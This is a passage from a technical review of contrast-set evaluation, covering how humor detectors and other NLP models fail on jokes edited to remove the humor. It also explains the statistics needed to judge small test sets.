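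The sentence parser failed most strikingly. It scored 95.7% on a standard parsing test but was consistent on only 17.3% of the contrast sets. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". When the experts changed the ending to "with great urgency", the new phrase belonged to "demanded". The parser hardly ever changed its answer in such cases. It seems to have based its answer only on the words "demanded talks with". An ordinary test set would probably never contain both sentences, so it wouldn't reveal this problem.

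It also helps to record what kind of change each edit makes. On DROP, the model had an F1 of 67.5% when the experts added a step of reasoning to a question, but 47.3% when they changed the order of events. A humor test could group edits by the oppositions West and Horvitz found in satirical headlines, and report separate scores for edits that change someone's stature and edits that remove an obscenity.

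Edited pairs are a good test only if the edits are hard enough. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) used language models as editors and found that classifiers often did better on contrast sets written by GPT-4o than on the original test set. Passing such an easy contrast set is weak evidence that a detector works.

### How later models do

The models in the 2020 study are out of date, and its result on film reviews no longer holds for newer models. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) report that the best fine-tuned model labelled 95.7% of the edited reviews correctly, 0.3 points below its ordinary score. The gap was larger on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, where the best model scored 79.3% on the edited items, 9.9 points below its ordinary score.

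They also prompted Flan-T5-11B, a larger model trained to follow instructions, with eight examples per task. Its consistency was well above the 2020 figures on four datasets, including Quoref and ROPES, but remained low on everything except film reviews. On BoolQ and DROP, better ordinary scores didn't reliably bring better consistency. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't help on any dataset. The comparison also favors Flan-T5, because its training had included the training data for all of Gardner and colleagues' tasks.

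Newer tests use the same all-or-nothing scoring:

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Every answer in the set right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CondaQA | RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 54.1% | 12.7% |
| CondaQA | RoBERTa-large, with extra training on negation | 68.0% | 33.4% |
| CondaQA | Llama3.2-3B, prompted | 58.9% | 14.8% |
| CRTBench | GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| CRTBench | GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| CRTBench | o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |
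| Humanity's First Exam | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Humanity's First Exam | GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |

CondaQA is the closest to a contrast set in Gardner and colleagues' sense. Crowd workers took Wikipedia passages that contain a negation and rephrased it, removed it, or changed what it applies to. A model gets a set right only if it answers the same question correctly for every version of the passage. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) calls this measure arguably more important than accuracy. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) improved RoBERTa by first training it to predict whether the next sentence would contain a negative word such as "unable", but it still got only a third of the sets right. These models are small, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do.

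*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) introduces CRTBench, in which each set has a logic question and four rewordings. The accuracy in the table is for the original question. GPT-5.4-mini does as well as GPT-5.4 on the originals but far worse on whole sets. Only some of the rewordings reverse the answer, and those weren't the hardest. GPT-5.4-mini got both the original and the reversed version right in 94.6% of sets, but only 72.4% when the rewording swapped and negated the two halves of an "if" statement, which keeps the answer the same. Its low consistency is therefore mostly a failure to give the same answer when it should, whereas an unfunned text tests for the opposite fault, giving the same answer when it should change.

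*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 136 sets of four similar, easy questions, many with images. Each question is asked four times, and a model passes a set only if all 16 answers are correct. The five best models passed 85.8% of the sets on average. That is high for so strict a test, since a model that got 97% of answers right, with scattered errors, would pass only 61%. The edits between questions don't have to change the answer, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so the scores measure general reliability more than sensitivity to edits. In 8% of the wrong answers, however, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of noticing the changed detail. A detector that keeps calling an edited joke humorous may be making a similar mistake.

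The clearest recent evidence of insensitivity to edits comes from adding one word. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) added a negation to questions that a model had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%. In the rest, they repeated the one answer that the negation rules out. Among the six open models whose confidence the researchers measured, repetition was more common when a model was more confident in its original answer. Some of these failures may be more reasonable than they look, because hardly anyone asks what is *not* the capital of Spain, and a model might treat the "not" as a slip. Unfunned headlines don't have this problem, since a good edit reads like ordinary news.

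### How far to trust a score from 100 items

Small test sets give rough scores. If a detector's true accuracy on some kind of text is p, its score on n randomly chosen texts varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard deviations, so a common 95% interval around an observed score p̂ is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

In the final tweet test, the detector got 18 of 97 edited jokes right, a score of 18.6%. The formula gives a margin of ±7.7 points, or a range of about 11% to 26%. The detector is clearly worse than a coin toss on these edits, but 97 edits are too few to distinguish a true accuracy of 15% from one of 22%. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many edits.

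The formula breaks down near 0% and 100%. If a detector gets all 100 items right, the interval is 100% ± 0, as if no error were possible. The Wilson interval avoids this by asking which true accuracies would make the observed score unsurprising. With z = 1.96, it runs between

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 18 out of 97, this gives an interval of 12% to 27%, almost the same as before. For 100 out of 100, it gives 96.3% to 100%, so a model with a perfect score could still misclassify about one text in 27. Kelly and colleagues used this interval where their models scored 100%.

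When calculating consistency, n is the number of contrast sets, so 100 aligned pairs count as 100 items, because the two texts in a pair are not independent. Uncertainty estimates for overall accuracy on the 200 texts must also account for this dependence. Kelly and colleagues did so by resampling whole sets at random many times, recalculating the score each time, and reporting the range that contained 95% of the results.

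McNemar's test, which Tan and Blanco used, compares two detectors on the same texts. It ignores the texts that both got right or both got wrong and counts only those that one detector alone got right. Suppose one detector gets 60 of 100 edits right and the other gets 50. Their separate intervals overlap, but the difference may still be real. If the better detector alone was right on 15 texts and the worse one alone on 5, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time, so the difference is probably real. If the split was 30 to 20, the gap is still ten points, but chance would produce one at least that large about 20% of the time. The accuracies are the same in both cases, so researchers should publish each detector's answer to every item.

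These calculations account only for the chance selection of test items. They don't account for wrong labels, or for an editor who makes the same kind of edit every time. If GPT-4 always removed jokes by deleting an odd adjective, a thousand such pairs would give a narrow interval around a score that applies only to that kind of edit.

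## A humor detector tested on edited tweets, then retrained

In their 2024 study, Horvitz and colleagues tested a humor detector on tweets edited by GPT-4, then added some edited tweets to its training data to see whether its score would improve. The scores of 69.5% on ordinary tweets and 18.6% on edited ones come from the first version of the paper, from February 2024. The revised version, from June 2024, gives a score of 22.6% on edited tweets and lower scores after retraining than the first version did. It also gives separate scores for jokes and other tweets, which show what got worse after retraining.

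### The tweets and their labels

For *Humor Detection in English-Hindi Code-Mixed Social Media Content*, Khandelwal, Swami and colleagues (2018) collected 10,478 tweets on topics such as sports, politics and entertainment, and kept the 3,543 that mix English and Hindi. One humorous tweet starts with a Hindi saying about someone who gets lost in the morning and comes home in the evening, and ends "then we must thank GPS technology". Three students labelled the tweets, looking up hashtags online when they needed context. Their agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.821. This measure corrects for chance agreement, much as Krippendorff's alpha does.

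To avoid badly chosen negatives, Khandelwal and colleagues took both humorous and non-humorous tweets from different areas, so that a classifier couldn't succeed by telling sports from news. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, still labeled 69.3% of tweets correctly using surface cues (letter sequences, words and hashtags), and 68.5% using letter sequences alone.

By 2024 only 2,951 of the tweets were available. In *Revealing the impact of synthetic native samples and multi-tasking strategies*, Mazumder, Kumar and Patro (2024) count 1,759 humorous and 1,192 non-humorous tweets in what seems to be the same set. The original collection had 1,755 humorous and 1,698 non-humorous tweets, so nearly all the missing ones are non-humorous. A detector that always answers "humorous" is therefore right about 60% of the time, and 69.5% is only ten points better.

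Mazumder and colleagues prefer F1 to accuracy because of this imbalance, but F1 has the same weakness here, since always answering "humorous" gives an F1 of 0.75. Their naive Bayes classifier scored 0.74 and their best model 0.83. Such texts are still difficult for newer models. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 4 31B to detect satire in Romanian mixed with other languages. Its F1, averaged over the two labels, was 72.6% on sentences that people had checked.

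### How the experiment worked

The detector was Hing-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa that other researchers had already trained further on mixed Hindi-English tweets before it was trained on humor labels. Horvitz and colleagues tried six learning rates (how far each training step moves the parameters) and six batch sizes (how many tweets each step uses). They chose the combination that worked best on the original data and kept it for all later runs.

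They had no aligned pairs of tweets to show GPT-4, so they had it edit 50 humorous training tweets without examples, picked nine good results, and put those in the prompt for the remaining tweets. In one published pair, the original reads roughly "Brother, we're not so idle that we'd watch the India–Bangladesh test match". GPT-4 replaced the slang word for "idle" with "time", so the writer now just doesn't have the time. The edit removes the insult to the match but keeps the hashtag and nearly all the other words.

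Horvitz and colleagues then trained the detector on three versions of the data. The first was the original training set of about 1,770 tweets, of which roughly 700 were non-humorous. GPT-4's edits replaced 25% of the non-humorous tweets (about 175) in the second version and 50% (about 350) in the third. All the edits had passed GPT-4's own humor filter.

The edited tweets replaced ordinary non-humorous tweets in the training set, so its size and balance of labels stayed the same. The retrained detectors therefore can't have improved just by seeing more data or a larger share of non-humorous tweets. But they also saw fewer real non-humorous tweets, so a lower score on ordinary tweets could come from training on the edits or from losing the tweets they replaced.

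One test set was the 591 held-out ordinary tweets. The other was the 97 edits approved by the bilingual annotators, all made from humorous tweets in the first set. Horvitz and colleagues trained each version five times with different random seeds, which control things like the order of the training tweets, and reported the median score.

| Non-humorous training tweets | Ordinary tweets, first version | Edited tweets, first version | Ordinary tweets, revised | Edited tweets, revised |
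|---|---|---|---|---|
| All original | 69.5% | 18.6% (18 of 97) | 67.9% | 22.6% (22 of 97) |
| 25% replaced by edits | 69.0% | 39.2% (38 of 97) | 67.7% | 34.0% (33 of 97) |
| 50% replaced by edits | 66.3% | 66.0% (64 of 97) | 62.1% | 57.7% (56 of 97) |

In the columns for ordinary tweets, the first version gives plain accuracy, while the revised version gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on jokes and the accuracy on non-humorous tweets. A detector that always gives the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

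The revised paper, unlike the first version, also describes weighting each tweet's loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction) by the inverse of its label's frequency during training. With 61% humorous tweets and 39% non-humorous ones, an error on a non-humorous tweet counts about 1.6 times as much as an error on a humorous one. This makes the detector less likely to label a tweet humorous just because that label is more common, and it may be why the original detector did slightly better on the edits in the revised paper than in the first version.

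In the first version of the paper, replacing half the negatives for retraining lowered the detector's score by 3.2 points on ordinary tweets and raised it by 47.4 on edited ones, after which it did equally well on both. In the revised version, balanced accuracy falls by 5.8 points on ordinary tweets and rises by 35.1 on edited ones. Horvitz and colleagues changed their conclusion to match. They first reported a "small cost" to accuracy on the original dataset, but in the revision they say that accuracy fell on that dataset's humorous tweets and that the model still does poorly on unfunned tweets after retraining.

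### Where the gain came from

A detector could do better on the edits simply by answering "not humorous" more often. The revised scores make it possible to check this, because they give the share of each kind of tweet that the detector labelled humorous:

| Non-humorous training tweets | Jokes | Edited jokes | Ordinary non-humorous tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All original | 80.3% | 77.4% | 43.1% |
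| 25% replaced by edits | 78.4% | 66.0% | 44.6% |
| 50% replaced by edits | 68.4% | 42.3% | 44.1% |

The original detector labelled jokes and jokes with the humor edited out as humorous at almost the same rate, with a gap of 2.9 points. The gap between jokes and ordinary non-humorous tweets was 37 points, so the detector must have used features that differ between those two groups and that GPT-4's edits mostly leave in place.

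After half the negatives had been replaced, the detector labelled 68.4% of jokes and 42.3% of edited jokes humorous, a gap of 26 points. A higher threshold for answering "humorous" probably couldn't have produced this gap alone. If the original detector gives jokes and their edits similar probabilities, raising its threshold until it labels 68.4% of jokes humorous would still leave about 65% of the edits labelled humorous. On this rough estimate, a stricter threshold would account for about 12 of the 35 points gained on the edits, and the rest would be a real improvement in telling GPT-4's edits from jokes.

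The detector also got worse at its original task. It recognized fewer jokes but labelled ordinary non-humorous tweets humorous as often as before, so the gap between the two rates shrank from 37 points to 24. It apparently learned to rely less on features that jokes share with their edited versions, including some that had helped it recognize jokes.

### How firm the numbers are

The scores on edited tweets varied a lot between training runs. In the first version, the 66.0% has a standard error of 9.5 points. If this is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, as is usual, then the five runs had a standard deviation of 9.5 × √5, or about 21 points. A single detector trained this way could easily have scored 45% or 85%.

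With only five runs, a 95% interval extends about 2.8 standard errors in each direction. This strictly applies to an average and not to a median, but it gives an idea of the uncertainty:

| Non-humorous training tweets | Edited tweets, first version | Edited tweets, revised |
|---|---|---|
| All original | 15–22% | 12–33% |
| 25% replaced by edits | 26–52% | 11–57% |
| 50% replaced by edits | 40–92% | 41–74% |

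In both versions, the detector trained with half its negatives replaced does clearly better on the edits than the original detector. Replacing a quarter clearly helps only in the first version. In the revised version, the 11-point difference is about the size of its standard error.

The small number of test items adds a separate uncertainty. The 95% margin of error is about 9 points either way for 64 correct answers out of 97, and about 10 for 56 out of 97. More training runs wouldn't reduce this, because every run uses the same 97 edits. They would reduce the uncertainty from variation between runs, but Horvitz and colleagues would have needed about 45 runs instead of five to bring the revised standard error of 6.0 points down to 2.

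### When retraining pays

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how many of the texts a detector has to label resemble the edits. Let q be that share, o the detector's accuracy on ordinary tweets, and e its accuracy on edited ones. Its expected accuracy is

A(q) = (1 − q) × o + q × e

Suppose a second detector is worse on ordinary tweets (o₂ < o₁) but better on edited ones (e₂ > e₁). Setting the two expected accuracies equal and solving for q gives the break-even share:

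q* = (o₁ − o₂) / [(o₁ − o₂) + (e₂ − e₁)]

In the first version, replacing 25% of the negatives lowered the score on ordinary tweets by 0.5 points and raised it on edited ones by 20.6, so q* is 0.5/21.1, or about 2.4%. Increasing the replaced share from 25% to 50% lowered the ordinary score by another 2.7 points and raised the edited score by another 26.8, so q* for that step is about 9%. The original training data is therefore best if fewer than 2.4% of incoming texts resemble the edits, the 25% mix is best from there up to about 9%, and the 50% mix is best above that.

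The same calculation with the revised scores gives 1.7% and 19%, so the best choice of detector can depend on which version's scores are used. If 10% of incoming texts resemble the edits, the 50% mix has the highest expected accuracy under the first version's scores, at 66.3%, compared with 66.0% for the 25% mix and 64.4% for the original. Under the revised scores it has the lowest, at 61.7%, compared with 64.3% for the 25% mix and 63.4% for the original.

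The lower break-even point is especially unreliable. It depends on a loss of 0.5 points in one version and 0.2 in the other, both smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. If the true loss is zero, the 25% mix is at least as good at any q.

Balanced accuracy also treats ordinary tweets as if half of them were jokes, which is true of few real collections. Retraining reduces accuracy mostly on jokes, so its net benefit depends on how common they are. If 60% of ordinary tweets are jokes, as in this dataset, then based on the revised scores for each label, the detector retrained on the 50% mix overtakes the original when about 18% of incoming texts resemble the edits. If only 10% are jokes, the figure is about 6%. A filter for a general feed would therefore benefit from retraining at a lower share of such texts than a program that sorts texts from a joke website.

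These figures are based on the assumptions that every incoming text belongs to one of two groups, that each group is as hard to classify as the matching test set, and that all errors are equally bad. Someone who mainly wants to find jokes would care more about the 12-point drop in jokes recognized. Nobody seems to have measured q for real tweets. GPT-4's edits are a stand-in for serious tweets that look like jokes, and the 591 ordinary tweets presumably already contain some of those.

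### What the design leaves open

GPT-4 wrote the edits for both training and testing, with the same instruction and the same nine examples, so the retrained detector may have learned to recognize GPT-4's wording rather than the absence of humor. Turgeman and colleagues trained models on dad jokes and GPT-4 Turbo's edits of them. Those models scored over 90% on more examples of the same kind but only 59% to 71% on the three other humor datasets, which shows how much a test with the same editor can overstate a detector's ability. Part of that drop must come from the change in the type of humor, so it doesn't isolate the effect of GPT-4's style.

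In the headline experiment, however, classifiers trained on GPT-4's edits did fairly well on edits by human players, so they had learned something besides GPT-4's style. To check this for tweets, researchers could ask bilingual speakers to edit the same held-out jokes that GPT-4 edited. If the retrained detector did about as well on their edits, GPT-4's style would not explain its improvement, but if its score fell back towards 22.6%, style probably would. Edits by a different language model would be a cheaper but weaker check, since two models may write alike.

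Every text in the edited test set is non-humorous, so the retrained detector could also be labeling texts "not humorous" because they show any sign of editing. Testing it on jokes that GPT-4 had reworded but kept funny would show whether it does this.

The first version didn't report how many unedited jokes the detectors recognized. The revised version fills most of this gap, but its figures cover all the jokes in the test set, about 360, rather than the 97 that GPT-4 edited. Those 97 are needed to calculate contrast consistency, the share of pairs in which a detector classifies both the joke and its edit correctly. If the detectors do as well on them as on the full set, contrast consistency is at least 3% for the original detector and at least 26% for the one with half its negatives replaced (the accuracies on jokes and edits added together, minus 100%). Finding the exact figures would require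 no new training, only running the detectors on the 97 jokes, which the researchers already have.

Separating the effect of the edits from the effect of losing real negatives would require new training runs. One run could add the 350 edits and keep all the original tweets, with the loss weights adjusted for the new balance of labels. If jokes were still harder to recognize, the edits would be the cause. Another could remove the same 350 tweets without replacing them, which would show the effect of the removal alone. A third could replace them with 350 new, unedited non-humorous tweets. If that also raised the score on edited jokes, much of the benefit would come from new negatives of any kind.

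Horvitz and colleagues also stopped at 50%, so the best proportion could be higher, or between the points they tried. Their supply of edits may have limited them. GPT-4's filter kept 45% of the edits in the sample that the annotators rated. At that rate, the humorous training tweets, a little over 1,000, would yield fewer than 500 edits, enough to replace about two thirds of the negatives. Replacing more would take several edits per joke or a less strict filter.

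The filter also makes the training edits differ from the test edits. All the training edits had passed it, but only about 48 of the 97 test edits would have, judging by the annotators' ratings. People found the other 49 serious, but GPT-4 still called them humorous. Scoring the two groups separately would show whether the retrained detector handles the doubtful cases or has improved mainly on edits like those in its training data.

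## Why detectors still call an edited joke funny

Before retraining, the tweet detector labelled edited jokes humorous almost as often as the originals. This can happen even if a detector has learned which word makes the joke. Suppose a classifier gives every word a fixed weight, adds up the weights, and converts the total s into a probability of humor with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A joke has ten ordinary words with a weight of +0.2 each and a punch word with a weight of +1.5, for a total of 3.5 and a 97% probability of humor. An editor then swaps the punch word for a serious word with a weight of −0.5. The total falls to 1.5, but the probability is still about 82%, so the label stays "humorous".

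The ten ordinary words contribute +2.0 no matter which word the editor puts in place of the eleventh, so the label changes only if the new word has a weight below −2.0.

In naive Bayes, a word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio between its frequency in the jokes and its frequency in the negatives. A weight of +1.5 means the word is about 4.5 times as common in the jokes, and +0.2 means it is only 1.2 times as common. One word with a weight of +0.2 is very weak evidence of humor, but ten of them multiply the odds by about seven. Weights this small could easily come from a difference in topic or source between the jokes and the negatives.

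If the same classifier were trained on aligned pairs, the shared words would be equally common in both classes, so their weights would be close to zero. The punch word alone would then give the joke an 82% probability of being funny, and its replacement would give the edited version 38%, so the classifier would label both correctly. This only works for punch words in the training data. Most new jokes depend on a word or combination that the classifier has never learned to weigh, so word counts are of little use on aligned pairs.

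The attention layers in BERT and RoBERTa combine information from the whole text, so a word's weight depends on its context. "God" can count for more in front of "diagnosed with bipolar disorder" than in a headline about a church. But in the last step, the classifier still computes a weighted sum of numbers that describe the text and turns it into a probability. Some of those numbers may reflect the mismatch between "God" and "diagnosed", while others reflect topic or tone. An edit that fixes the mismatch leaves the topic and tone unchanged, and the numbers that reflect them may be enough to keep the total above zero, so that the classifier still labels the text funny.

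### BERT on satirical headlines

Peyrard and colleagues studied this in detail using the headlines from Unfun.me. They trained each model on 18,832 pairs and tested it on 1,867, in two formats. In the single format, the model labels one headline at a time as funny or serious. In the paired format, the same model processes both headlines of a pair, and a classifier uses the two results to pick the funny one. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time in either format.

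| Model | Single headlines | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 51.1% | 51.5% |
| Same design as BERT, without pretraining | 52.2% | 61.1% |
| GPT-2 probabilities | 52.6% | 70.4% |
| BERT, with only the output layer trained | 53.6% | 68.9% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 64.5% | 76.6% |
| DistilBERT (a smaller BERT), fine-tuned | 65.1% | 77.7% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 64.9% | 75.5% |

Fine-tuned BERT labeled 64.5% of single headlines correctly, so its accuracies on jokes and on edits add up to 129%. It must therefore have labeled both headlines correctly in at least 29% of pairs, a measure called contrast consistency. If it rarely got both wrong, it gave both headlines the same label in about 70% of pairs.

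The GPT-2 scores come from a baseline that treats surprising text as funny, using an older language model, GPT-2, to estimate how probable each headline is. In the paired format, the baseline picks the less probable headline as the funny one, and it is right 70.4% of the time without any training on humor. In the single format, it calls a headline funny if its probability is below a threshold chosen on the training data, and it barely beats guessing. This is probably because a headline's probability also depends on its length and on how rare its names are. A serious headline about an obscure company can be less probable than a joke about Obama. These influences mostly cancel out within a pair, but a detector labeling a single headline has no serious version to compare it with.

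For 254 of the test pairs, annotators had already recorded what kind of contrast the player's edit removed:

| Contrast | BERT, single | BERT, pairs | GPT-2, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable/absurd response | 70.4% | 90.7% | 88.9% |
| Possible/impossible | 66.5% | 82.1% | 79.0% |
| No violence/violence | 65.7% | 81.6% | 84.2% |
| High/low stature | 64.7% | 89.2% | 87.2% |
| Normal/abnormal | 63.0% | 84.9% | 81.5% |
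| Good/bad intentions | 60.6% | 72.3% | 70.2% |
| Non-obscene/obscene | 58.2% | 98.9% | 91.8% |

BERT scores best on obscenity when it compares pairs and worst when it classifies single headlines. In a pair, it can pick the headline about Tiger Woods returning to sex over the one about golf. On its own, the golf headline still contains everything else that was in the joke. But only about 18 of the pairs involve obscenity, so the 58.2% score on single headlines could be off by 16 points either way. Jokes about good/bad intentions are hard in both formats. To see the joke in "BP ready to resume oil spilling", a reader has to know that oil companies spill oil but don't plan to, and "spilling" is a normal word to find near "oil".

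Fine-tuned BERT was also significantly more accurate on larger edits in both formats, but the GPT-2 baselines were not. Peyrard and colleagues measured the size of an edit by Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of distinct words across the two headlines that appear in only one of them. Deleting "Delicious" from the species headline gives a distance of 0.2, because one of the five words appears in only one version. Changing "God" to "Bob Dylan" gives a distance of 0.43, because three of the seven words appear in only one version.

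The word-weight model predicts this, because a larger edit removes more of the words that keep the total high. For the single format, Peyrard and colleagues suggest a different reason: headlines that need a large edit are often such obvious jokes that they are easy to recognize. Editors could test the two explanations by writing a small and a large edit of the same headline. If edit size itself matters, the detector should do better on the large edit.

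### The attention head that finds the joke

BERT has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. Each head assigns weights to the words of a text, which determine how much information it takes from each word. Peyrard and colleagues took headlines in which the player had changed exactly one word, and checked which heads gave that word the most weight. The most surprising result is that one head, the sixth in layer 10, stood out in BERT fine-tuned on single headlines. For example, it found the right word in "Lutheran minister arrested on charges of boring young children", in which the player presumably changed "boring".

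| Rule for guessing the word the player changed | Correct |
|---|---|
| The word with the most weight in this head | 37% |
| The last word | 12% |
| The last word of the grammatical type that players changed most | 11% |
| The word GPT-2 finds least probable | 10% |
| A random word | 8% |

The head did not respond to the serious replacement in the same position, so it wasn't just responding to position or grammar. When the researchers replaced the funny word with a random one, the head's response was 60% as strong, so it responds partly to words that don't belong. Similarly, the FunLines and Humicroedit model classified about half the serious texts as humorous after a program swapped a noun for a similar-sounding but unrelated word. The head appeared again when the researchers repeated the training with other random seeds, and DistilBERT developed something similar.

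This counts against a crude version of the surface-cue explanation, in which a detector learns only topic and style. BERT had learned something about where the joke is, even though nothing in its training data marked the changed words. But it was trained on aligned pairs, in which the edited words are almost the only difference between the classes. Training on jokes and unrelated non-jokes does much less to encourage such a head. RoBERTa did not develop one even when trained on the aligned pairs, and the tweet detector is related to RoBERTa.

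The head also seems to be unnecessary, because RoBERTa was just as accurate without it. And finding the funny word is not the same as basing the label on it. Peyrard and colleagues tested this by masking one word at a time and checking whether BERT's label changed:

| | Masking the word the player changed | Masking another word |
|---|---|---|
| Funny headline | 24.0% of labels changed | 13.4% |
| Serious headline | 6.2% | 9.5% |

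Masking the funny word had almost twice the effect of masking another word, but it left the label unchanged 76% of the time. This looks a lot like the word-weight example, in which the punch word has the largest weight but the rest of the text is enough to keep the label without it. Masking differs slightly from unfunning because it leaves a gap instead of a serious word. It also tests only the word. To test the head, the researchers would have to switch it off and measure how much accuracy falls.

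They also found that fine-tuning changed BERT's attention mostly in its last layers, and concluded that BERT relies on meaning more than on vocabulary or grammar. This finding is weaker evidence than the masking test because topic and tone are also aspects of meaning, and they are surface cues if they happen to predict the label.

### Why three studies of the same headlines disagree

Peyrard and colleagues' accuracy of about 65% is hard to reconcile with two later studies that used headlines from the same game. RoBERTa appears in all three:

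| | Peyrard and colleagues | Horvitz and colleagues | Baranov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 18,832 pairs | 3,882 pairs | 1,253 headlines |
| Test data | 1,867 pairs | 375 pairs | 358 headlines |
| Filter on test pairs | None, or top-rated edits only | Original rated funny, edit rated not funny | Edit rated successful |
| Same headline in training and test? | Possible | No | Possible |
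| RoBERTa | 64.9% accuracy | 72.7% accuracy | F1 of 0.92 |
| Other models | BERT 64.5% | Mistral-7B 80.3% | Naive Bayes, F1 of 0.10 |

The choice of metric explains almost none of the difference in scores. In Baranov and colleagues' data, 46% of the headlines are humorous, so an F1 of 0.92 means an accuracy of 92% or 93%. Chance can't explain the difference either, because the margins of error are about 2 points for the largest test and 3 for the other two. More training data evidently didn't help, since the study with the most has the lowest score. Mistral probably does better than RoBERTa because it is larger, but size doesn't explain why RoBERTa's own scores differ by nearly 30 points.

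Many of the players' edits were still funny, but these failed edits don't explain the detectors' low scores. Peyrard and colleagues tested the models on 754 test pairs whose edits had received the highest possible rating from every rater. RoBERTa scored 64.0% on these and BERT 64.1%, slightly lower than on the full test set.

BERT's errors are not limited to the headlines that people find doubtful. In West and Horvitz's early data, most raters judged 65% of unedited *Onion* headlines satirical, and the raters were evenly split on another 27%. For edited headlines, 36% seemed serious to most raters and 32% split them evenly. Counting each even split as half right, people would score about 79% on the originals and 52% on the edits, or 65% overall, the same as BERT. On the 754 selected pairs, people would score about 89%, while BERT stays at 64%. The 89% is too favorable to people because the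 pairs were selected using their ratings, which makes them right about every edit by definition.

Horvitz and colleagues also required a high funniness rating for the original, which removes weak jokes as well as weak edits. This may explain part of the eight-point gap between their RoBERTa score and the earlier one, though they also tuned the learning rate before training. They reserved the best pairs for prompts, development and testing and trained on the rest, so cleaner training data does not explain the gap.

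The split between training and test data could also affect the scores, but it can't explain why Peyrard and colleagues' score is the lowest. Horvitz and colleagues kept all versions of a headline in the same part and used only one edit of each. Peyrard and colleagues give the sizes of their training and test sets in pairs, and many headlines have several edits. If they assigned pairs at random, a test headline with one other edit would have an 81% chance of also appearing in training. This overlap should raise their score, because a model could memorize the originals as jokes.

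In Baranov and colleagues' data, the naive Bayes model trained on Unfun had an F1 of 0.10 when tested on Unfun, which is a sign of a problem with the split. A coin toss would score about 0.48. The model wasn't simply calling everything serious, because it scored between 0.52 and 0.73 on eight of the other nine datasets. The naive Bayes models trained on those nine datasets scored 0.29 to 0.56 on Unfun, all well above the model trained on Unfun itself.

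This is what would happen if one version of a headline was often in the training data and the other in the test set. Suppose the training data contains the serious version of a headline about Obama's declaration of a swine flu emergency. Naive Bayes then learns that "declaration", "swine" and "emergency" are typical of serious headlines, and labels the funny original in the test set serious. If the funny original is in the training data instead, it labels the serious version funny. With a random 70/10/20 split by headline, this would affect roughly 70% of the test set. Baranov and colleagues describe removing exact duplicates but do not mention keeping pairs together, so this explanation is probable but unconfirmed.

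Separated pairs should make the task harder for RoBERTa too, so they don't explain its score of 0.92. The best explanation may be capital letters. In the one pair that Baranov and colleagues print, they are common in the original headline and rare in the edited version. RoBERTa distinguishes capitals from small letters, while word-count programs often convert everything to lower case first. RoBERTa learned the task in one pass through 1,253 headlines, which suggests an easy cue. The Combined model, whose training data included thousands of additional *Onion* headlines, scored even higher on Unfun, with an F1 of 0.97.

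Both Peyrard and colleagues and Horvitz and colleagues print mostly lower-case headlines from their experiments, which fits their lower scores. This explanation is still conjecture, but retraining RoBERTa with every headline in lower case would settle it.

The reported number of pairs is also puzzling. West and Horvitz have released copies of the game's database from July 2018, March 2020 and February 2023. Horvitz and colleagues found 11,831 valid pairs in the 2023 copy, but Peyrard and colleagues had already reported 23,113 two years earlier. Neither paper explains the difference. Duplicates or empty entries might account for it, and if many of them were in the training data, they could have lowered BERT's score.

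### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

A detector could fail on edited jokes for at least four reasons. It may rely on surface cues that the edit leaves in place. It may lack the knowledge needed to see that the edited text is ordinary. The labels may be wrong, because the edit is still funny. Or the editor's style may be unfamiliar and push the detector towards "humorous" for reasons unrelated to the joke. Each of these predicts a different result if the researcher changes one more thing:

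| Explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Surface cues | Rewrite the serious version in different words, with the same meaning | The detector now labels it "not humorous" |
| Missing knowledge | Add a sentence of background to both versions | The detector now tells them apart |
| Wrong labels | Keep only pairs whose raters all agree on both halves | Accuracy rises sharply |
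| Unfamiliar style | Have the same editor reword ordinary serious texts | The detector labels more of them "humorous" than before |

A fifth control, useful whatever the explanation, is an edit of similar size that keeps the joke funny, such as replacing "Delicious" with "Tasty" in the species headline. Suppose the detector's total is 3.5 for the original, 3.2 for the "Tasty" version and 1.5 for the serious one. Unfunning lowered the total by 2.0, but 0.3 of that seems to come from changing a word at all, leaving 1.7 for the loss of the joke. If the "Tasty" version also scored 1.5, the detector would be reacting to the edit and not to the humor. The detector labels a text "humorous" unless its total falls below zero, so all three versions get the same label. Researchers should therefore compare totals or probabilities as well as labels.

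For the tweets, wrong labels are the easiest explanation to reject, because annotators had approved all 97 edits and the detector still got only 22.6% right. Unfamiliar style is possible, but GPT-4's wording would have to make a tweet seem more humorous to the detector by almost exactly as much as removing the joke made it seem less so, which would be a coincidence. Surface cues are a simpler explanation for why the detector labelled jokes and edited jokes humorous at nearly the same rate.

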